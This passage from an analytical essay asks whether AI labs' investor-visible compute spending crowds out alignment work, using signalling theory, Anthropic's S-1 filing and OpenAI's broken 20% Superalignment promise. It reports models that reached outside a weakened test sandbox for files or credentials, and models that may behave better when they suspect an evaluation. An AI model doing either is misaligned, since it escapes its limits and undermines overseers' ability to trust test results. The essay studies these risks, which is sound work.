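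Polk and Sapienza's first finding, that accruals and investment rise together, could come from signalling. Suppose w rises at a company because its managers are about to sell shares. They then have more reason to make this year's profit look better and to overbuild. Accruals and capital spending would rise together even if investors were never fooled. Only the poor returns afterwards point to overvaluation, so the case against signalling depends on them.

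### Research that becomes capital spending

Studies such as Terry's suggest that managers cut research to reach earnings targets. Canace, Jackson and Ma (2018), in *R&D investments, capital expenditures, and earnings thresholds*, found what looks like a shift from hidden investment in research to visible investment in buildings and equipment. Companies that narrowly reached an earnings threshold reported unusually high capital spending, but their total spending on research and capital was about the same as usual.

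But the shift was mostly a change in accounting. Suppose a company buys $10 million of laboratory equipment that will last five years. If it expenses the equipment, counting the whole cost at once, this year's profit falls by $10 million. If it capitalises the equipment, recording it as an asset and spreading the cost over five years, profit falls by only $2 million. Capitalising therefore lets the company report $8 million more profit that year without cancelling any research. Canace and colleagues infer that most of the extra capital spending was research that companies had capitalised, so total research hardly changed.

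Companies have plenty of opportunity to do this. *Accounting for R&D*, by Canace, Jackson and colleagues, surveyed 184 experienced financial officers, and over 90% said their companies capitalised at least some research spending. So when a company reports less research spending and more capital spending, a researcher can't conclude that it has moved engineers or money from one to the other.

Relabelling probably doesn't explain every cut, because in Terry's data the companies that just reached analysts' forecasts showed no extra growth in capital spending. Companies also postpone visible spending. *The Timing of Asset Purchases to Achieve Earnings Thresholds* found that managers adjust capital spending to reach quarterly targets, since it affects the depreciation they must deduct. They largely reverse the change the next quarter, so this looks more like a delay than a lasting loss of investment.

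Britain's change of accounting rules offers a better test because it altered how companies reported the same research. The old rules allowed companies to expense development costs, while the new international rules required them to capitalise those costs under certain conditions. Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin (2023), in *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency*, found that companies that kept expensing continued to cut actual research to meet earnings benchmarks, while those that switched to capitalising stopped doing so and instead reduced the amount they counted as an expense.

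The comparison between the two groups makes it less likely that some other event in Britain caused the change. However, companies had to meet conditions before they capitalised research, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Capitalised research is also both easier for investors to see and reduces this year's profit by less, and managers might have stopped cutting for the second reason alone. The study examined whether managers stopped underspending, so it doesn't show whether they then spend too much on research that investors can see.

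### What researchers have tested directly

In studies, investors usually treat visible spending as good news, including research spending when a company announces it. Tong and Zhang write in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia* that earlier studies had mixed results, but some found that share prices rise when companies announce more research, even alongside disappointing earnings.

Share vesting also provides a direct test of what happens when managers become more concerned about the current price. Companies often pay executives in shares that they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares vest. These dates are usually fixed well in advance, so they are unlikely to depend on how good this year's projects are. Edmans, Lewellen and Fang (2017) found that chief executives cut investment in long-term projects when their shares vested, and took other actions that raised the share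 price in the short term. This supports the view that a higher w changes investment, but the change was towards underinvestment, whereas signalling predicts overinvestment in projects whose size investors can see.

Motohashi, Takada and Tseng (2025) studied a rule that required every company to expense all its research. Before the rule, companies could choose whether to expense or capitalise research, and could use that choice as a signal. Financially strong companies could expense it to show lenders that they could afford the lower reported profit, and companies short of money could capitalise it to draw shareholders' attention to good projects. Motohashi and colleagues argue that, under the rule, companies short of money lost a reason to prioritise good projects, and investors found those projects harder to identify. Their results support this.

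This is evidence that companies use visible choices to communicate what they know about their projects. But the choice was how to account for research, which a company can change without spending more. Aghamolla and colleagues studied signalling through the amount invested, but according to them, companies signal by cutting investment when hit by a temporary shock.

None of these studies directly tests Bebchuk and Stole's overinvestment result. To test it, a researcher would need companies whose spending was already visible to investors, and an event that revealed how productive that spending was, such as a new rule requiring companies to publish their customer contracts. If the companies had been overspending to signal, they would spend less after the event and become more valuable. Such a rule might also lead over-optimistic investors to correct their mistakes, so the researcher would have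 to check share returns from before the rule. Poor returns after heavy investment would point to over-optimism, while normal returns would point to signalling.

Dessaint and colleagues' study comes fairly close, because it found that companies with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved. If most of these companies had been overspending to impress investors, better information should have led them to invest less. The increase may have come from projects whose size investors could not see well, where the theory predicts underinvestment. Even so, the result suggests that underinvestment was the more common problem among these companies.

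## What outsiders can see of AI labs' spending and results

The theory applies to AI labs only if their investors can see how much they spend on compute, do not know how productive that spending is, and cannot see their alignment work. The best evidence on whether investors can see compute spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which an American company describes its finances and risks before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its S-1 on October 26. The company added third-quarter results and a total for its long-term contracts on November 2, and revised that total on November 10.

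### The compute bill

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
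| First | $3.3 billion | about 70% |
| Second | $5.6 billion | about 48% |
| Third | $9.8 billion | 58% |

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter cost, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the third-quarter share. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, and subtracting the second-quarter cost gives the first-quarter cost.

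In 2025, Anthropic spent 160% of its revenue on compute. The research group Epoch AI had come close to that figure using press reports, before the company filed anything. According to those reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers. That implies serving customers cost $2.7 billion, which brings total compute spending to $6.8 billion, or about 151% of revenue.

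A researcher who measured Anthropic's investment by its capital spending, as Polk and Sapienza did for ordinary firms, would miss nearly all of it. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies pay for the buildings and machines, and Anthropic's promise to rent them lets these companies borrow the money.

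### Why the totals differ

Journalists have quoted very different totals for these promises, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future compute and infrastructure leases in the October filing |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus an estimate for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 |
| Roughly $800 billion | A broader count of the commitments in the October filing |
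| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30, from the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The revised total for purchases and leases, from the November 10 amendment |

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as leases. Forlini instead describes a deal with various providers, signed on December 31, 2025. That date is hard to reconcile with the rest of the filing, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to only about $105 billion at the end of 2025.

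*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) both put the total at about $800 billion. At the end of June, Anthropic had purchase commitments of $265.6 billion as well as the $321.4 billion of leases. It then signed or amended agreements worth about another $245 billion, which brings the sum to about $832 billion. Some of the filing's measures overlap, as Global Data Center Hub warns, so a total of around $800 billion is plausible.

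Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is the best-documented figure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that substantially all of it relates to compute and infrastructure. The total leaves out another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

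Investors also know roughly when Anthropic has to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion in the period up to the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

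Spending signals managers' confidence only if the company can't quietly cancel it. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's contracts include minimum payments however little capacity the company uses. But either side can cancel Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at 90 days' notice. At the planned rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $9 billion during the notice period. The spending Anthropic cannot cancel is therefore better evidence of its managers' confidence than the headline total.

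The nearest comparable figure for OpenAI is a forecast of about $750 billion in compute spending by 2030, given in a Chinese news report by 龙, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, which draws on the technology news site The Information. Anthropic's $451.6 billion for roughly the same period includes only signed contracts, so the two figures don't show which company will spend more. The same report puts Anthropic's announced deals at a total of $517 billion as of early September, so much of the spending was public weeks before the S-1.

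Large cloud companies publish their capital spending every quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $91 billion in 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024. But that money also pays for search, video and machines that Google rents to others, including Anthropic, which has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion. Investors therefore can't tell from the total how much compute Alphabet's own lab, Google DeepMind, received.

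### Results that investors can check

Investors can also see some of what the compute produces, most plainly revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports run rates, which are recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

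Revenue responds quickly to the quality of new models, so a company that spent heavily on a disappointing model could not hide it for long. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. When the company's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47% in the third quarter, Mowshowitz partly blamed a period when its models compared less well with its rivals' in practical use.

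An investor who estimates productivity by dividing revenue by the cost of compute can be misled by changes in prices. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.07 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, which overstates any fall in the productivity of its compute. About half the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

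A deeper problem with the ratio is that most of the compute in the first half of the year went to research and development, which brings in income only later. Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so its revenue depends partly on how much compute it could get. To judge whether the company overspends, investors would need to know how much the last dollar spent on compute brings in, which even a perfect average would not show.

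Independent benchmarks measure capability more directly, but the results, including which company seems to be ahead, depend on how the testers run them. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which organises it, verified a 100% score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

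Another measure is pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, before a company turns the model into a product. OpenAI published a record of this loss for its own base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although the usual relationship between compute and loss would suggest a slowdown.

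This is close to the information that investors in the data centre example lacked, because it bears on what a lab gets for its compute. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which outsiders don't have. It also chose when to publish, and a lab has more reason to publish good news than bad. Investors also can't work out from a lower loss how much money a model will make.

So investors know a fair amount about productivity, which weakens the argument that labs overspend. In the data centre example, a 50% chance that investors would learn θ removed three quarters of the waste. The chance seems high for the compute that trains this year's models, since customers and testers will judge those models within months, but low for contracts that run from 2031 to 2045.

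The managers may not know much about those later years either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If a manager knows no more than her investors about demand in 2035, she can't signal anything about it by signing a larger contract for that year.

Still, managers see models months before release and know how their own research is going. Anthropic disclosed some of this in the November 2 amendment, saying that it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. Investors learned of this from Anthropic and had to take its internal estimates on trust.

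### How much alignment work a lab does

Outsiders know much less about alignment work. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' spending into compute for research, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate even the total cost of staff. Downing's account of the S-1 divides compute between research and serving customers. An alignment experiment and one meant to improve a model's mathematics would both count as research.

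Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty doesn't set a safety budget, so outsiders can't get the missing figure from it. Mowshowitz thinks that in its S-1 Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look as much like a normal company to investors as possible. If so, a lab preparing to sell shares may prefer not to draw attention to what it spends on alignment, even when the amount is large.

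System cards, the documents that labs publish alongside new models, mainly describe tests and their results. They can show that a lab did some safety work, but not how many people did it or how much compute they used. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveys them about their safety teams. The answers help, but investors cannot easily verify a self-reported head count or a promised share of compute, such as the 20% that OpenAI pledged to alignment in 2023.

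The most usable estimates come from counting published research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. This shows which problems the companies were willing to write about. It is a poor measure of spending, because a paper may take two people a month or a large team a year, and companies keep some of their safety work private. If investors began to judge labs by the number of papers, managers would have a reason to move researchers from unpublished work to work that produces papers.

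The percentages that commentators sometimes give for a lab's safety spending are unusable without a source and a definition. Suppose a lab spends 5% of its research compute on experiments that everyone would call alignment, and another 20% on training that makes its models follow instructions more reliably, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. The lab could honestly report a safety share of 5% or 25%. One percent of Anthropic's total compute bill was $89 million in the first half of 2026.

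Accounting rules explain part of the gap, but labs also disclose less than they could. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score the largest AI developers out of 100 on what they make public about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The researchers changed their questions and added companies in 2025, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became that much more secretive. But they found that developers disclosed especially little about how much compute they had used to train their models. An investor may therefore know a lab's total spending to within a few hundred million dollars but not know how much its latest model cost.

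### How good the alignment work is

Even if a lab published its alignment budget, investors would still have to judge what the money had achieved. This is hard even for the lab, partly because the failures that matter most may be rare. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, engineers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves no more than about 0.3% of the time, which could still mean as many as 3,000 failures in a million tasks. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence, they would need about three million clean tests.

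A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so adding more tests is not enough if the model can recognise them. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

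The low figure could reflect a large improvement in alignment, a better ability to recognise tests, or both. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose the same share applied to the 1,000 clean tests above, and that the engineers could learn nothing from good behaviour under suspicion. They could then rely on only 40 clean tests, which are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%, more than twenty times the earlier limit. This is a pessimistic reading, since a suspicious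 model may behave no differently from an unsuspecting one. But a model may also have suspicions that it doesn't express.

Some alignment work is also meant for models that don't exist yet. A team might spend three years on a method for supervising systems more capable than today's, and the lab wouldn't learn whether it works until those systems exist. Even if nothing went wrong after that, managers might not know whether the method had prevented an accident or there had been little danger.

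The manager of the reliability programme knew φ, its productivity, but she would underspend even if she didn't. She would use her average estimate of φ instead and cut her spending by the same proportion. She might also underestimate φ, in which case she would spend too little even if w were zero.

Labs' uncertainty about the quality of their own alignment work also limits what investors could learn from a published alignment budget. Investors would see the amount spent but not the quality of the work, as with the data centre. A lab with good alignment work might then overspend on it to prove its quality, but only if it knew its work was better than its rivals'.

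Outsiders get some evidence about the quality of labs' alignment work, because independent testers examine models before release and labs report some of the failures they find. Misbehaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, because a model that suspects it is being tested has little reason to pretend to be worse than it is. So investors are more likely to learn that a lab's alignment work is bad than that it is good.

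| | Can outsiders see it? | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Seen | Anthropic's quarterly costs and long-term contracts; forecasts and press reports for OpenAI | The cost of each model; the lab's share of spending at companies such as Alphabet |
| Capability | Partly seen | Revenue, independent benchmarks, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss | Results for unreleased models; income from capacity that starts years from now |
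| Amount of alignment work | Unseen | Indirect signs, such as counts of papers and what companies say about their own teams | Spending, compute and staff that outsiders can check |
| Quality of alignment work | Partly seen | Test results and reported failures | Behaviour when a model does not suspect a test; whether methods will work on future models |

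## Whether visible spending crowds out alignment work at AI labs

The claim that AI labs' spending on compute takes resources away from alignment work needs four premises.

1. Labs care about what investors think of them now, so w is above zero.
2. Investors take spending on compute as a sign that a lab has good prospects.
3. Investors cannot verify how much alignment work a lab does or how good it is.
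4. Compute and skilled staff are scarce inside a lab, so alignment work gets less of them when capability work gets more.

Without the scarcity, a lab would be like the software company with plenty of money. It might build too much and do too little alignment work, but building less would not help the alignment team.

At labs that depend on outside money, w is probably well above zero. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of about $6.7 billion, according to Tech Brew, so it has to keep raising money. A lab that raises $50 billion gives up 5% of the company if investors value it at $950 billion before the investment, and 10% if they value it at $450 billion. But Stein's argument about start-ups suggests this pressure may harm alignment work less than it seems to, since investors who expect a young company to lose money won't pay much more for it if its losses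 are slightly smaller.

Crowding out is also easy to confuse with low spending or a falling share of spending. Suppose a lab's alignment budget grows from $100 million to $200 million while its total spending grows from $1 billion to $10 billion. Alignment's share falls from 10% to 2%, even though its budget doubles. The $200 million may still be far below the efficient amount. But to show crowding out, we would need evidence that the lab would have spent more on alignment if it had spent less on compute.

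### How share prices react to AI spending

If investors see compute as a sign of promise, a company's shares should rise when it raises its spending plans. The largest listed AI companies announce those plans with their quarterly results. The table shows how their shares moved on the first trading day after each announcement.

| Trading day | Company | Capital spending news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
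| 30 October 2025 | Alphabet | Plan for 2025 raised to $91–93 billion | +3% |
| 30 October 2025 | Meta | Plan for 2025 now $70–72 billion, with much larger growth in 2026 | −11% |
| 11 December 2025 | Oracle | Plan for the financial year raised by $15 billion, to about $50 billion | −11% |
| 29 January 2026 | Meta | Plan for 2026 of $115–135 billion | +10% |
| 29 January 2026 | Microsoft | Record quarterly spending of $37.5 billion | −10% |
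| 6 February 2026 | Amazon | Plan for 2026 of about $200 billion | −6% |

Meta's shares fell 11% in October and rose 10% three months later, when it announced a much larger spending plan. But Meta released other news on the same days, including a one-off tax charge of nearly $16 billion in October and strong advertising growth in January. McConnell and Muscarella could exclude announcements that coincided with earnings, but doing so here would leave no announcements to study.

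Meta lost more than $200 billion of market value in one day in October, although the top of its planned spending range for the year had not changed. Investors were probably reacting to what the company said about later years, or to doubts about what the spending would earn.

Alphabet's shares rose that same day. Alphabet rents machines to other companies and could cite contracts its cloud customers had already signed, while Meta uses its machines mainly for its own products and had no comparable figure. So investors may welcome spending when they have separate evidence that it will earn a return. In the data centre example, they had no such evidence and had to judge productivity by the spending itself.

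Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The whole market fell, so this is weak evidence of how investors react to a single company's spending plan.

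If investors start to mark companies down for building more, their reaction will help test whether managers build to raise today's price. Managers with that motive should then build less. Labs that keep ordering compute must have another motive, although contracts they have already signed will keep their spending high for some time.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in the months the table covers, so the evidence comes from larger companies with other businesses. It doesn't support a general rule that more visible spending raises those companies' share prices.

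### OpenAI's promise of 20%

If capability work crowds out alignment work, alignment teams should lose resources when compute is scarce. The best-known case is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to this effort over the four years.

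Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen people told him that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the compute it set aside would soon have become a small share of its total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the company's capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip. The next table assumes that OpenAI had secured about 103,000 H100 equivalents when it made the promise, and that it set aside a fifth of those throughout.

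| Year | OpenAI's estimated compute (H100 equivalents) | A fifth of the 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20,600 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 20,600 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 20,600 | 1% |

The promise may have covered more than this, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. It may also have covered less, if OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over four years. The team would then have received about 5% of the 2023 compute each year, or 0.3% of the 2025 total.

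Kahn's account is good evidence that the team received less compute than OpenAI had promised, but weaker evidence of crowding out. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2024, so it could have given the team more chips without shrinking any other project. Its managers evidently preferred other uses, but these included serving ChatGPT users as well as training new models. The team may also have lost influence after Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023.

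Outsiders learned that OpenAI had not kept its promise only because people talked to a journalist, ten months after the announcement. Such a promise is as weak a signal as a data centre order that a company can quietly cancel, because the company can break the promise without outsiders noticing.

OpenAI has also done the opposite of what crowding out predicts. Tech Brew reports that in 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its unreleased Astra models and said it was slowing development overall. Altman said safety mattered more than any company's momentum. However, announcing a pause is itself a visible act, and a pause does not necessarily give an alignment team more chips or staff.

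Investors may be part of the audience for such announcements. Fudan University describes how Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Outside observers linked the call to the filing. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but if investors value a reputation for caution, a lab could gain by talking about safety without doing more safety work.

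### How much compute there is to take

Anthropic has published one estimate of the share of its AI research compute used for safety work. The share was 6% in the week from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% doesn't directly measure the effort that goes into safety. A team could employ many of the lab's best researchers and still use few chips. Data from a single week also can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

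Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out what it would cost a lab to change that share. In the model, every unit of compute goes to capability research, safety research or customers:

capability share + safety share + customer share = 100%.

Gan starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share gives the safety team twice as much compute after half a year. The lab begins with a system that can automate coding and takes 18 months to build one that outperforms top human experts.

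Research speeds up with the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its compute cuts its speed by about 29%, not 50%. If capability research gets x% of compute, Gan's formula for the time the lab needs comes to

months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)).

| Capability research | Safety | Customers | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 18.0 |
| 55% | 0% | 45% | 17.5 |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 18.6 |
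| 50% | 10% | 40% | 18.0 |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | 22.1 |

By this formula, a lab that moved all its safety compute to capability research would finish only about 16 days sooner. Doubling the safety share at the expense of capability research would delay it by about 18 days. If the extra compute came from customer services instead, the lab would finish on time, but those services would be worth about 6% less over the 18 months.

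These numbers suggest that a lab has little to gain by taking compute from its safety researchers, because they have so little of it. A lab in a close race may still want the 16 days, but it would probably save more time by shortening its pre-release tests or moving good engineers from alignment to capability work, neither of which the model includes.

The benefit of extra safety compute also grows slowly. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no compute of its own and the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Doubling safety compute therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth.

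Gan still finds that a larger safety share would be very valuable, given the danger the model assumes. The model starts from a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk. Raising the safety share to about 15% by giving customers less lowers the chance to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early, when knowledge protects against more of the later danger, lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. If the chance starts at 25%, early safety work lowers it to 14%.

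If those assumptions are roughly right, 5% is too low. In 2024, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton proposed spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, though a share of budgets is a different measure from a share of compute. A low share could also have causes unrelated to investors.

Gan argues that whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on how much of a lab's compute goes to research. If the share is above about 64%, taking compute from capability research harms customers less than taking it from them directly, because the research is then delayed only slightly. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and the company's internal use. On those figures,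 the compute should come from capability research.

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and it has not had enough to meet demand. Capability work, safety work and customers therefore compete for the same chips, at least until new ones arrive. Gan infers that Anthropic values using compute for research more than the revenue from selling it. A manager who only wanted to improve this quarter's figures would sell more compute to customers. But a manager with a short horizon might still favour research if investors pay more attention to new models than to revenue, or if she wants to stay ahead of rivals.

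Over a few years, a lab with enough money can also buy more compute instead of taking it from the alignment team. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Their share is growing, so this may soon change.

Gan's model cannot show whether investors cause a low safety share, because in it a regulator chooses the shares, the lab has no aims of its own, and total compute grows at the same rate whatever happens. It does give a sense of scale. If alignment work does lose out at AI labs, losing compute to capability research may matter less than losing people and time.

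### Safety results that outsiders notice

A lab that wants to impress outsiders might also shift its safety work towards projects with visible results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether common safety tests measure anything that would not improve anyway as a lab makes its models more capable.

"Safetywashing" combined each model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on each safety test followed it across many models. Many followed it closely, including scores on tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics. Others did not. For example, more capable models were no less likely to flatter their users, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

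A lab could therefore put all its money into capability and still report better results on many safety tests. Alignment work would then suffer even if the team kept all its chips, because the lab would have less reason to fund it separately. However, the study compares models and tests rather than budgets, and it doesn't show that any lab chose its tests for this reason. Some of the improvement is also real, since a model that knows more will give fewer false answers by mistake.

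Delaney, Guest and Williams counted AI labs' safety papers and asked which kinds of research the labs had reason to pursue. In three areas, they found few or no papers and little prospect that the labs' incentives to do the research would grow stronger: building misaligned models to study them, the safety of interactions among many AI systems, and designs that are safe from the outset.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and focused less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. If labs were dropping alignment for work that outsiders notice more, we might expect alignment papers to become a smaller share of their output. But the study doesn't cover unpublished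 work.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, shifted its priorities from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team had found a complete explanation difficult to reach, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs on its products on such methods, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

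This apparent shift from long-term to short-term work may reflect a shorter deadline rather than a short horizon. If the team believes very powerful systems will arrive soon, a method that takes ten years may be worth little even to someone with a w of zero. The new work also isn't obviously easier for investors to see, since they can read a paper about how a model represents ideas but can't easily check how well a monitor inside the company works. The stated reasons are about what is useful and feasible, and nothing in the change itself contradicts them.

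### Reasons to fund alignment anyway

Visible spending may help alignment researchers, who often need strong models to study and use. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked together on an open-ended safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

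The humans had far fewer hours, and the agents could keep trying to improve their score on the task, whereas much alignment work has no such score. Still, the result suggests that better models can raise φ, the productivity of hidden work. In the software example, a rise of about 13% was enough to offset crowding out. Labs would have to use the models for alignment work too, not only to build more capable models.

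Customers also pay for some kinds of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides an AI model to competing businesses. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. A business's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b/N^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents, and N is the effective amount of data used to train the model to be safe. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

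The provider in Tsoy's model pays nothing when an accident happens. It still has a reason to make its AI safer, because this saves the businesses money and lets the provider negotiate higher fees. But it may get only part of the savings. If it gets half, it will stop when another dollar of safety work saves the businesses two dollars, although the work would be worth doing until another dollar saved only one. So a lab can spend too little on safety even if everyone can see what it does and it doesn't care about its share price.

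The businesses tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors. Competition can therefore increase safety work, but Tsoy considers only everyday failures, not catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that competition should lead AI companies to prevent many ordinary accidents, which damage the product, while neglecting research into rare disasters that haven't happened yet.

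Founder control may lengthen a lab's horizon. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he doesn't have to fear dismissal or a hostile takeover, though he still needs a good share price when the company sells shares or pays staff in stock. But a long horizon doesn't guarantee caution, because a founder who expects AI to shape the next fifty years may be especially determined to build it first.

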